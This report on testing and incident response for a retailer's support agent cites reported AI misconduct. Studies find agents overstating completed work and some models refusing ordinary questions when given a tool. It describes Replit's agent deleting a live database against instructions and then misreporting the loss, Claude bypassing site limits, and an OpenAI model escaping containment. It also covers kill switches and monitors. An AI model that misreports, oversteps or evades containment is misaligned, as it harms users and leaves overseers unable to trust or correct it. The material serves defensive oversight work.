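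Agents overstate their work even when they have all their tools. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents required to review a set of files left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files.

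Often the agent has done some of the work and reports all of it as finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 false claims, 69.3% of those it examined, as overstating the success of a task. One agent merged some code, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong place. A demoted support agent could easily make a similar mistake, because it can still find the order, confirm that the kettle is under warranty and quote the refund policy, but it can't issue the refund.

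The retailer can check for this by comparing each reply with the record of tool calls. If a reply states that the agent has refunded, emailed or changed something, the host should look for a matching successful call. If there isn't one, the host can hold the reply and show the customer a fixed message instead. The host shouldn't block every mention of a completed refund, because some customers received one before 2 p.m. and will ask about it.

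### Fewer tools can also improve answers

Removing tools may help at least some models. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 questions that the models could answer from their own knowledge, once with no tools and once with a related but unneeded tool. The models answered 98.2% correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it.

| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Called the tool |
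|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100% | 16.0% |

When given a tool, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed most of the questions it had answered correctly without one, even though it rarely called the tool. For example, it correctly identified an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tools, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. The model seems to have treated the tool as a limit on what it was allowed to discuss. Adding a one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised its score from 23.4% to 64.4%.

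A support agent with a refund tool might likewise refuse to explain how to descale a kettle, then start answering once the tool is gone. But the retailer's agent keeps its three read tools, and a model that treats its tools as the limits of what it may do could decide that it can now discuss only orders, customer records and help pages. Two of the six models were almost unaffected, so the retailer may see no change. After a demotion, it would be sensible to add a sentence to the agent's instructions saying that it can still answer general questions.

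### When a tool disappears during a conversation

In nearly all of these tests, the tool was missing or broken from the start, whereas a demotion takes away a working tool, possibly after the agent has used it in the same conversation. Liu and colleagues kept the set of tools fixed throughout each task and left changing sets to future work. Cheng and colleagues removed the tools before the agent began. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes tests in which agents had to read a file after the researchers had disabled the tools for reading it. As in a demotion, the instructions no longer matched the tools, but the agents had not used those tools earlier in the task.

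To examine the effect of earlier tool use, Paturi and colleagues repeated each question in a conversation where the model had already called the tool successfully. The models recovered 410 of the 1,056 correct answers they had lost when the tool became available, but they lost 232 others. Earlier events in a conversation can therefore change how a model treats its tools. However, the tool was still available in all of these conversations. The researchers did not test a model that had used a tool and then lost it, as the retailer's agent has at 2 p.m.

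The smart-home experiment by Zhan and colleagues removed a permission partway through a run, but its main results don't establish whether a demoted assistant admits that it can no longer control the lamp.

Tools do disappear mid-session. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a server using the Model Context Protocol can remove a tool at any point and notify the host, which then fetches the new list. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of 13 coding agents, found that six set their tool list at the start. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, rebuilds its list every time it calls the model.

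*Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) describes a direct test of tool removal in OpenHands, open-source software for coding agents. A server added a tool that doubled a number, used it to turn 21 into 42, and withdrew it after the result had been saved in a report. The next call to the tool failed, but the report remained readable. Software should do the same in a demotion, blocking the action and leaving earlier work intact. The test did not measure what a model tells the user afterwards.

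Removing a tool mid-conversation could be harder for a model to handle than the benchmarks suggest, because the conversation already contains successful refunds and perhaps a promise of another. It could also be easier, because the host can announce the change when it happens. The evidence does not show which effect is stronger.

Even a benchmark that matched the situation exactly would not reliably predict how the retailer's agent behaves, because results depend on the host software as well as the model. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) reran several benchmarks with the same host software. On a test of whether models avoid irrelevant tools, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 77.7%, compared with 93.7% in the original set-up.

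The retailer therefore needs to test its own agent by removing the refund tool halfway through simulated chats, which could become part of its release checks. Some chats should include an earlier refund, and in others the agent should promise one just before the tool disappears. The retailer can run each chat twice, once with the tool removed from the list and once with it listed as disabled. The simulated customers should also be difficult. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) describes 100 tasks that include denied permissions and users who claim the matter is urgent, insist on a particular answer or ask the agent to hide the failure. A customer who has just lost a promised refund is likely to do at least one of these.

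## Are reduced modes tested as thoroughly as the full configuration?

Read-only and draft-only modes are probably tested less thoroughly than the full configuration, but no survey, audit or system card (a developer's account of how it tested a product) from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare how they are tested. The available evidence covers related questions, such as whether companies have ever tried their kill switches, and most of it suggests that reduced modes get little attention.

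### What developers publish

A company that buys an agent can rarely look up how it behaves with its write tools off. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information as of the end of 2025. Only four had a system card for the agent itself rather than the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 of the 30, the developer disclosed no results from its own safety tests. These figures measure disclosure, since the researchers did not test the agents, and developers could have tested read-only modes without publishing the results.

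Some products may have no reduced mode to test. On certain business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A company using one of these platforms would have to build and test a read-only mode itself.

System cards sometimes compare a model with and without a particular tool. OpenAI ran the same three tests on its 2025 model GPT-5 with web browsing on and off to measure its hallucination rate, meaning how often it made false statements. These are the results for the version that reasons before answering.

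| Test | Browsing on | Browsing off |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| LongFact-Objects | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| FActScore | 1.0% | 3.7% |

With browsing on, the model did about equally well on all three tests. Turning browsing off raised the rate by a little over half on the first test and nearly quadrupled it on the third, so the scores with browsing on could not be used to predict where the model would struggle without it. Browsing is a read tool, so turning it off is more like removing the retailer's help-page search than blocking its refunds.

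Published scores can also mislead if the reader doesn't know which tools were enabled. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a system card for an agent that browses the web, reports better results for the older model o3 than o3's own system card did, because the earlier tests ran without browsing.

Developers already vary other settings depending on what they are testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update*, the company runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for most use, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. A retailer could vary permissions in the same way, testing for harmful actions in full mode, where the agent can do the most damage, and measuring usefulness in read-only mode, where its abilities are most limited.

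### A comparison of permission modes

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test by permission level. It lists 599 outcomes that a coding agent might bring about, such as deleting a file outside its project or reading a file of passwords, and works out which were possible in 13 configurations of three products.

OpenCode has a normal mode called Build and a restricted one called Plan, which blocks the ordinary tool for editing files. Plan left the agent's command line available, so the two modes allowed the same 537 outcomes, none of which needed a person's approval. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the command line, and the number of possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76.

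A tester who tried only the blocked editing tool would have concluded that OpenCode's Plan mode worked. The retailer should therefore check that each write tool is blocked and that no other route lets the agent move money or change a record. Chen and colleagues measured what an agent could do in each mode, but not how often it would do so or how good its answers were.

### What companies say about their own testing

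Surveys of companies cover switching AI off, but not running it with fewer permissions. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing* (2026) surveyed 459 security, compliance and technology professionals and found that only 21% of their organisations had deployed a kill switch for AI. Of the organisations with AI in production, 23% had never tested their shutdown process from start to finish. On credentials, 19% had never tested whether they could revoke an outside party's access.

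Kiteworks sells controls of this kind, so it has an interest in reporting that they are missing. Its claim that 79% of organisations lack a *tested* kill switch comes from subtracting the 21% that have deployed one, so it doesn't measure testing.

Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) describes a similar poll by the backup company Keepit. Of more than 300 IT decision-makers, 94% were confident that their recovery plans covered AI agents, while 32% tested those plans monthly. Monthly testing is a demanding standard, and the other 68% may include companies that test every quarter. Still, if many companies haven't tested shutting an agent down, they probably haven't put more effort into testing a read-only mode.

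Studies of how companies test agents in general are more informative. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 75% of the teams it studied in depth had no benchmark set (a fixed collection of tasks with expected results). They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) says that study covered 306 survey respondents and 20 case studies, and that 74% depended mainly on people to judge the results. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies linked to a startup accelerator. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product, and only three had structured test data with an automated process for running it.

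If a team learns about its agent only from live traffic, and customers always use the agent in full mode, the team has no data on read-only mode until the day of the demotion. A team with no fixed set of tasks also has nothing to rerun with the write tools off. This is the best reason to believe the testing gap exists, though it is an inference from how teams work.

In some companies, the full configuration may be tested less than the reduced modes. In the same study of production agents, 68% carry out at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Where that intervention is an approval, the agent already runs in something like draft-only mode, and nobody has tried it in full mode.

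### What the guidance asks for

AWS tells operators to test each fallback alongside the main function, and to check that it both runs without errors and produces acceptable results. Checking the results matters a great deal for an agent. If the retailer's agent answers every refund request with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", its software still runs without errors, but 400 customers an hour get no help with their refunds.

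The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend evaluating agents at different levels of autonomy and with different tools, models and resources. They want companies to do this throughout development, varying conditions such as the timing of the test and the presence of other agents. They also recommend regularly testing incident response plans and the teams that carry them out.

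Neither document specifies a number of tests or a pass mark. The agencies concede that current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use. They also warn that an agent may behave differently during an evaluation, which is a reason to gather some of the evidence from live traffic.

Others emphasise rehearsal. *The AI Security Gap*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, calls for fallback options and tested procedures as well as a written policy. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, the consultant Sumeet Chabria goes further: "A kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control." Chabria wants banks to rehearse who has the authority to act, what triggers the decision, what the fallback is and who tells the customer. A demotion raises the same questions, with the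 added complication that the agent is still talking to customers while staff work out the answers.

### Failures in ordinary software

The evidence about untested fallbacks is better for ordinary software. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 serious failures that users reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users.

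In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected a non-fatal error, but the code for handling it then did the wrong thing. Simple tests of that code would have exposed the underlying fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures. Some of the code was obviously unfinished, such as error handlers that programmers had left empty or marked with a comment like "TODO".

Two of the study's other results apply more directly to demotion. Configuration changes played a part in 23% of the 198 failures, and most of those changes were valid ones that enabled a feature, sometimes a rarely used one. A demotion is also a valid but rare change to a running system. In addition, 77% of the failures required more than one event, and in 88% of those the order of events mattered. So besides testing refunds and read-only mode separately, the retailer has to test a demotion that arrives between the refund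 and the confirmation email.

The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often error handling works. It also covers only one kind of software. Yuan and colleagues found that 74% of the failures always occurred when the same inputs came in the same order. A language model may respond differently to the same inputs each time, so one successful run of an agent is weaker evidence that it works than one successful run of a database.

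### Amazon's case against fallbacks

AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, explains why Amazon almost never uses fallbacks when something critical fails. Around 2001, Amazon's shopping site began to show shipping speeds next to its products. The web servers got these from a cache, a store of recent answers that reduced load on the main database. If its cache failed, a server would query the database directly.

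This worked for some months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every web server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. The whole site went down. Amazon's warehouses worldwide also stopped because they used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see shipping speeds.

Gabrielson argues that a bug in a rarely used fallback can go unnoticed for months or years, and that by the time the fallback runs, the engineers who wrote it have probably forgotten how it works. Testing the fallback in advance may not help much. Simulating one failed cache would not have revealed the problem at Amazon, which appeared only when many caches failed together.

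This seems to contradict AWS's advice to define a fallback for every function of an agent that an operator might disable. Part of the explanation is that Gabrielson defines a fallback as a different way to achieve the same result, which read-only mode mostly isn't. The agent still answers questions about parcels with its usual tools, but it stops issuing refunds. Removing a function leaves less to go wrong than replacing it with a second version.

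The exception is the 400 customers an hour who want something done. Staff now have to issue their refunds by hand. This is a fallback in Gabrielson's sense, and the retailer may not have used it for a year, so the handover to staff is the part of a demotion most likely to have deteriorated.

### Using the mode every day

Gabrielson accepts the objection that a mode in regular use doesn't decay in this way. When Amazon can't avoid a fallback, it runs the fallback in production as often as possible, until it is as reliable as the main route.

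The retailer could do this by sending a random 2% of its chats to a read-only version of the agent. That makes 20 chats an hour, of which about 12 need only an answer and 8 go to staff. After 150 hours, the retailer would have seen 3,000 real chats in read-only mode, and staff would have handled about 1,200 of them, enough to reveal an expired login or an outdated policy document. However, eight customers an hour would wait for a person when the agent could have helped them at once.

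A steady 2% doesn't test how the staff and the database cope with load, which is what brought down Amazon's site, or what happens when an agent is switched in the middle of a chat. To test these, the retailer could demote the whole agent for half an hour at a quiet time, with extra staff on hand, and then restore it. Neither exercise shows how a *faulty* agent behaves in read-only mode, because the agent is working normally both times.

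### The number of configurations

The retailer's agent has eight tools. If each has its own on/off switch, the number of possible configurations is

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2⁸ = 256

A ninth tool would double the number of configurations to 512. With three named modes (full, draft-only and read-only), there are three configurations to test, however many tools the agent has.

The difference is greater for switches between configurations. Three modes allow six switches, counting each direction separately, while 256 configurations allow 256 × 255 = 65,280 switches.

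Most of the 256 combinations would never come up, and some would be absurd, such as an agent that can issue refunds but can't read orders. But with individual switches, an operator chooses the combination during an incident and may choose one that nobody has tried, for example by turning off refunds and leaving account notes on.

The retailer could keep individual switches and test only 11 configurations: the three modes thoroughly and each of the eight single-tool shutdowns lightly. If an operator needs any other combination, the safer choice is read-only mode, which disables more than necessary but has been thoroughly tested.

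### The number of tests

A configuration that has passed every test may have passed very few. Suppose the true failure rate is p, and the retailer runs n independent tests. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true rate were any higher, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

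| Tests with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures an hour at 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 5% | up to 50 |
| 300 | about 1% | up to 10 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | up to 1 |

Suppose the retailer tests full mode 3,000 times and read-only mode 60 times and sees no failures in either. It can then rule out a failure rate above about one an hour in full mode, but only a rate above about 50 an hour in read-only mode.

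The failure rate could be higher for requests that ask for an action, where read-only mode differs most from full mode. If the 60 test chats have the usual mix of requests, only 24 ask for an action, and no failures in 24 tests gives an upper bound of about 12% on their failure rate. The retailer should therefore include a higher share of these requests in its tests than in real customer chats, and report their results separately.

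Testing all 256 configurations 3,000 times each would take 768,000 chats, while testing three modes as often would take 9,000. At an assumed 10 cents a chat, the retailer would spend $76,800 on all the configurations or $900 on the three modes each time it changes its model.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble what customers will ask. Three thousand rewordings of ten requests provide much weaker evidence than 3,000 different requests. The bound also doesn't cover kinds of requests that are missing from the test set.

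### A test plan for the support agent

The retailer can start with 1,000 real requests from its records, 600 that need an answer and 400 that need an action, with personal details removed. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, four of the five teams that built their own benchmark used material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. The tests should run on a copy of the retailer's systems, with a dummy payment service.

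| Test | Size | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The same requests in each mode | 1,000 requests × 3 modes = 3,000 chats | A wrong answer, or the wrong outcome for that mode |
| Refused writes | 4 tools in draft-only mode and 5 in read-only mode, with a few inputs each | Any unapproved change to a record, mailbox or payment |
| Demotion mid-task | 50 tasks × 6 switching points × 2 modes = 600 chats | The system loses, repeats or misreports an action |
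| Handover | 60 chats that staff take over | Staff have to ask the customer for information again |
| Full load | One hour at 1,000 requests | A slow checkout or an unmanageable queue |

The retailer has to define a good outcome for each mode before testing. For the broken kettle, full mode should end with one refund, one email, one account note and a reply that matches them. Draft-only mode should end with a proposed refund in the queue, no money moved and a reply explaining that a person will decide. In read-only mode, the agent should change nothing on the account, explain the restriction and pass the chat to staff.

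Existing scoring methods may not count the last of these as a success. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes tests in which researchers denied agents their tools. One agent admitted that it couldn't use a search tool and offered other approaches. Another answered from general knowledge and scored only 0.2. Agents that adapted sensibly received similarly low marks to agents that simply failed. A retailer that scored read-only mode with its full-mode answer key would make the same mistake, and might judge the mode useless when it is working as intended.

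The retailer also shouldn't reduce each mode to one score. If the agent gets 98% of questions right but handles only 78% of requests for action properly, the combined figure is 90%, which hides the weaker result. *HoosierHelp* (2026), a benchmark in which agents help people find social services, shows how large such differences can be. When a service matched the user's request exactly, GPT-5.4 found the right one 72.5% of the time. When none did, and the agent had to ask which condition the user would relax, it succeeded 55.8% of the time. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored 85.0% on the first kind of request and 38.3% on the second. These agents kept all their tools, so the figures don't predict the effect of a demotion.

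Privacy also needs its own score. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) treats capability and safety separately when testing whether agents leak data. An agent in read-only mode could answer a customer's question correctly but show them someone else's address.

For the 600 questions, the retailer should compare the modes request by request, because changes that cancel out don't show up in the totals. When Paturi and colleagues added an earlier tool call to the conversation, 74 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers became right and 86 right ones became wrong, but its score fell by only 2.4 points. The retailer should also repeat some requests within the same mode, so it can tell whether an answer changed because of the demotion or because the model varies between runs.

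### Checking what the agent claims

The retailer should check each final reply against the order, payment and email records, as it would in live use. This is more dependable than asking a second model whether the agent behaved honestly. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two AI judges assessed the same runs. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.58 when they sorted the agents' behaviour into categories and 0.91 when they compared the agents' answers with the known correct ones.

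The same experiments suggest that tests should include some tools that fail without an error message. Agents made things up when they accepted bad data immediately, before any attempt to retry. If the retailer tests only clear refusals from its gateway, it will miss the case where a half-disabled tool returns an empty list of orders.

The retailer should base the number of tests on how many false claims it could tolerate. If the agent makes none in the 400 requests for action tested in read-only mode, the upper bound on its false-claim rate is 3 ÷ 400, or 0.75%. At 400 such requests an hour, up to three customers an hour could still wrongly believe they have received a refund. To lower that bound to one customer every two hours, the retailer would need 2,400 test chats with no false claims.

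### Refused writes and mid-task demotions

The gateway is ordinary software, so the retailer can test whether it blocks a refund with a few attempts per tool rather than thousands, provided they include unusual inputs, such as a refund of $0.01 or an order from another country. After each attempt, the tester should compare all the records with a copy made beforehand, because the change may have happened by another route. In draft-only mode, the agent may save drafts, but the other four write tools must produce only proposals.

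The mid-task test is larger because the model's behaviour matters as much as the gateway's. The kettle request takes five tool calls, so there are six points at which the demotion can come: before the first call, between consecutive calls or after the last. The agent should tell the customer that the money is on its way if the demotion comes after the refund, but not if it comes just before. A test that always demotes the agent between chats would miss both cases.

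Half of these chats should continue until the retailer restores the agent. The tester can then check that it doesn't issue the refund twice or send an old draft.

### Testing the handover

Only people can judge the handover properly. The retailer should give 60 of the test chats to the staff who would take over after a real demotion and have them finish each case with their actual tools and permissions. Each handover should include the order number, what the customer wants, what the agent has promised and which actions have already gone through. The retailer can then measure how long each case takes and how often staff have to go back to the customer. Sixty cases won't reveal rare problems, but they would show if a quarter of handovers lacked an order number or half the team couldn't log in to the refund system.

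Customers' reactions matter too, and a study can test them by varying the mode. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an experiment with three versions of a messaging agent. One needed the participant's approval for every message, another only for messages that might contain sensitive information, and the last sent every message without approval. The retailer could likewise assign volunteers to different modes at random and ask whether they understood what would happen next.

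### Testing with a fault in place

All of these tests use an agent that is working correctly, whereas a real demotion follows a fault. The retailer should therefore repeat some of them with a deliberate fault, such as a refund policy that gives the wrong return period. The agencies recommend this general kind of test, known as chaos testing, in which engineers deliberately cause failures to see how a system copes. Read-only mode should stop every wrongful payment, so these tests are mainly useful for measuring how many customers the agent still misinforms, and whether steps such as displaying the written policy reduce that number.

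Test results apply only to the version of the agent that was tested. The agent at Anthropic that began asking another agent for code fixes did so after only its model had changed, so the retailer should rerun the test plan whenever it changes the model, the instructions or a tool. If a new version has to go live before its reduced modes have been fully tested, the retailer should plan as though it can only run the agent in full mode or shut it down until the results are in.

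## What do organisations do, and what are they advised to do, when an agent misbehaves?

In the best-documented cases, an organisation stopped something completely, then let it resume with less access. Government guidance from 2026 tells companies to prepare for both partial restrictions and full stops.

Most of the cases come from AI laboratories that were training or testing their own models. A laboratory that pauses a training run loses research time, but no customer is waiting for an answer. The retailer can therefore infer little about what it should do from the laboratories' willingness to stop, but it can still learn from how they stopped and restarted.

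| Response | What stopped | What continued | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent's use of live databases during development | Coding, with a separate development database | Permanent change | Replit restored the lost data and later added a planning mode |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some training of its latest models | Smaller-scale training and evaluation | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | A research model gained limited internet access in September |
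| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Work outside the pause | September 20 to October 1 | Training resumed without live internet access |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Live internet access in internal evaluations | The evaluations | From October | Unclear |

### Removing internet access

Among AI labs' responses, Anthropic's suspension of internet access most resembles a demotion. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published by Anthropic, describes cases where its model Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or reached data that a site had restricted. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic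 Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

The evaluations can continue, but the model no longer has a connection to the outside world. This goes further than read-only mode because it stops the model from reading the web as well as acting on it. If Anthropic had allowed Claude to fetch pages but not submit forms, Claude could still have accessed restricted data. Read-only mode also would not stop the retailer's agent from showing one customer another's record.

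The suspension covers only evaluations, but some of the cases arose while Anthropic's staff were using Claude for their own work. Evaluations without the live web also show less about how Claude behaves on real websites, where it had misbehaved.

The UK AI Security Institute made a similar change after testing another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, on a cyber security challenge. Internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

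Changing a default is a mild restriction, because testers can still turn the access on when a test needs it. The retailer could do something similar by giving its agent the refund tool only in chats that the host has classified as refund requests. The agent could then issue wrongful refunds in fewer chats, but this wouldn't correct its misreading of the policy.

### Replit's planning mode came later

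Replit makes an agent that writes software for its users. In July 2025 the agent deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. Replit now has a planning mode that prevents such changes, but the mode didn't exist at the time, so the company couldn't have responded by demoting the agent to it.

On July 20 Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company had begun separating development databases from live ones and was "actively working on a planning/chat-only mode" (Fortune, 2025). On October 1 Sawers (2025), writing for the software company Tessl, described the planning mode as recently introduced.

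Planning mode is close to draft-only mode. The agent can discuss a design and organise work into a task list, but it can't alter the user's code or data. Users choose the mode themselves, often before any work begins, which makes it different from a demotion. Masad presented the mode as an answer to complaints about the "code freeze". Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still write to the database when it ignored him.

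Replit's quicker fix was to separate the databases. Its apps had used a single database for both development and live customer data, according to HackerNoon. With two databases, the agent keeps its write tools but uses them on a copy. This works well for programming because developers normally test changes on a copy. It would not help the retailer's customers, because a refund issued through a dummy payment service would not reach them.

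The agent also told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible, but Replit restored the database from a backup, as SFist (2025) reported. A read-only agent could make the same false claim, and a customer who believed it might give up on recoverable data. The retailer should therefore work out the damage from its own payment and order records instead of asking the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies similarly recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs, and giving agents no write access to those logs.

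### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused work on its own models at least three times in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first pause. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model, then used the failures to design new tests. Like the retailer's wrongful refunds, these failures appeared only when people used the model for real work.

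The second pause, in August, was partial. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, but smaller-scale training and evaluation continued, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other jobs remained paused until OpenAI could move them to upgraded environments, with safety and alignment research given priority.

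These measures didn't prevent another incident. On September 20 a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI responded with a full stop, pausing all training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch failed, so a full stop also needs testing in advance.

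OpenAI fully stopped frontier training for 11 days, then resumed it without live internet access. That restriction has lasted much longer than the stop, and was still in place when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* appeared in November.

In a much smaller case, Aesthetify, the German cosmetic treatment company, also switched off its chatbot before repairing it. This is closer to the retailer's situation because the chatbot dealt with the public. But Aesthetify can probably manage without a chatbot more easily than the retailer can without its agent.

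A full stop and a reduced mode can therefore be two stages of one response. The retailer could switch its agent off for half an hour, check that the write tools are blocked and the banner is showing, then bring it back in read-only mode. This would be most useful if nobody had tested read-only mode recently. The drawback is that about 500 requests would arrive during the half-hour, and 300 of them would need only an answer, which the agent could have given in read-only mode.

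### Conditions for restarting

Anthropic also stopped some of its work in the summer of 2026, after models took unauthorised actions during cyber security tests. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted its internal ones, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training too. Reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous roles.

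Both companies made at least part of the restart depend on a condition. Anthropic's teams had to meet criteria, and many of OpenAI's jobs had to wait for a safer environment. A condition is better for the retailer than a fixed date because it makes someone responsible for showing that the work is done. The retailer might wait until reviewers have checked 300 of the agent's refund proposals and found no errors in the last 200.

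The laboratories' conditions mostly concern a model's surroundings, such as its network connections and monitoring. Those are the right things to check when a model has reached a system it shouldn't have. But the retailer's agent made a bad decision with a tool it was allowed to use, so better containment alone wouldn't justify giving the tool back.

### How quickly a laboratory can stop a model

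Organisations need time to decide on a response as well as to carry it out. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's new procedure for training runs and evaluations. Automated monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The same timings would be slow for the retailer, which could lose $800 in wrongful refunds during an hour of detection and discussion. The retailer could instead have a monitor demote the agent immediately and give staff 30 minutes to decide whether to restore its permissions.

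Carrying out the decision is much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a research model produces output and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. At the retailer, a 35-second delay would let through about four more requests for action. Most of the damage would happen before anyone had decided to act, so the retailer has more to gain from a good trigger for intervening than from carrying out the decision faster.

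OpenAI designed Control Room to stop model output if the system itself goes down. The retailer could apply the same principle by having its gateway refuse all write calls whenever it can't load its rules. Otherwise, a fault in the gateway could silently undo a demotion.

Anthropic uses a narrower automatic stop. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program called a classifier that looks for signs that a model is trying to leave its test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. When it finds one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person, while other tasks continue.

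This works best when the fault is confined to one task. If a single customer has confused the retailer's agent, ending that chat may be enough. But if the agent has misread the refund policy, it will make the same mistake with the next customer, and the retailer would keep ending chats one at a time without limiting the agent.

### What the May 2026 guidance recommends

The joint guidance from the six cyber security agencies supports demotion by recommending automatic limits on permissions, rollback of access and partial service. It also recommends that when a situation is uncertain, agents stop by default and refer it to a human reviewer.

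Keeping partial service could conflict with stopping when uncertain. If the refund system is down, the retailer knows what is wrong, and the agent can safely continue with everything else. If the agent is issuing wrongful refunds for an unknown reason, the advice about uncertainty seems more relevant. But the guidance describes an agent that stops and hands over an issue. It doesn't cover when an operator should switch off the whole agent instead of demoting it.

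The advice to stop when uncertain also depends on the agent noticing its uncertainty. Liu and colleagues found with *AgentAbstain* that models don't do this reliably. An agent that has misread a policy may not be uncertain at all. The retailer should therefore have the host enforce some stops, for example by referring every refund above $100 to a person.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest returning the system to an earlier version that behaved well. For the retailer, this could be better than a demotion or a full stop. If the wrongful refunds began an hour after someone rewrote the agent's instructions, restoring the old instructions might fix the fault and leave the agent in full mode. This would fail if the cause were something else, such as a mistake in the help pages or in the agent's saved memory. The retailer should therefore demote the agent first and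 test the earlier version before letting it handle refunds.

In one of the guidance's hypothetical scenarios, an attacker compromises an outside component connected to a retailer's customer support agent, which continues to rely on old authorisation decisions. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Demoting only the support agent would leave those agents with their write tools. The retailer would need to restrict every agent the attacker could have reached, and a full shutdown might be simpler.

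The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. A retailer that followed this advice strictly might decide after an incident that the agent should never have handled refunds, and make the demotion permanent.

### What the October 2026 practices recommend

In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, two of the agencies behind the May guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It notes that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The retailer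 is not the main audience, but much of the advice on preparation suits it well.

The practices, which call the systems they cover "super intelligence", define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction that compromise the operator's policies or controls. NIST gives unauthorised financial transactions as one example, so a run of wrongful refunds could qualify. If an attacker had planted text telling the agent to issue the refunds, the practices would count them as instructed and treat the attack as the main cause. The retailer should block the refund tool in either case, but the cause affects what it must fix before restoring the agent.

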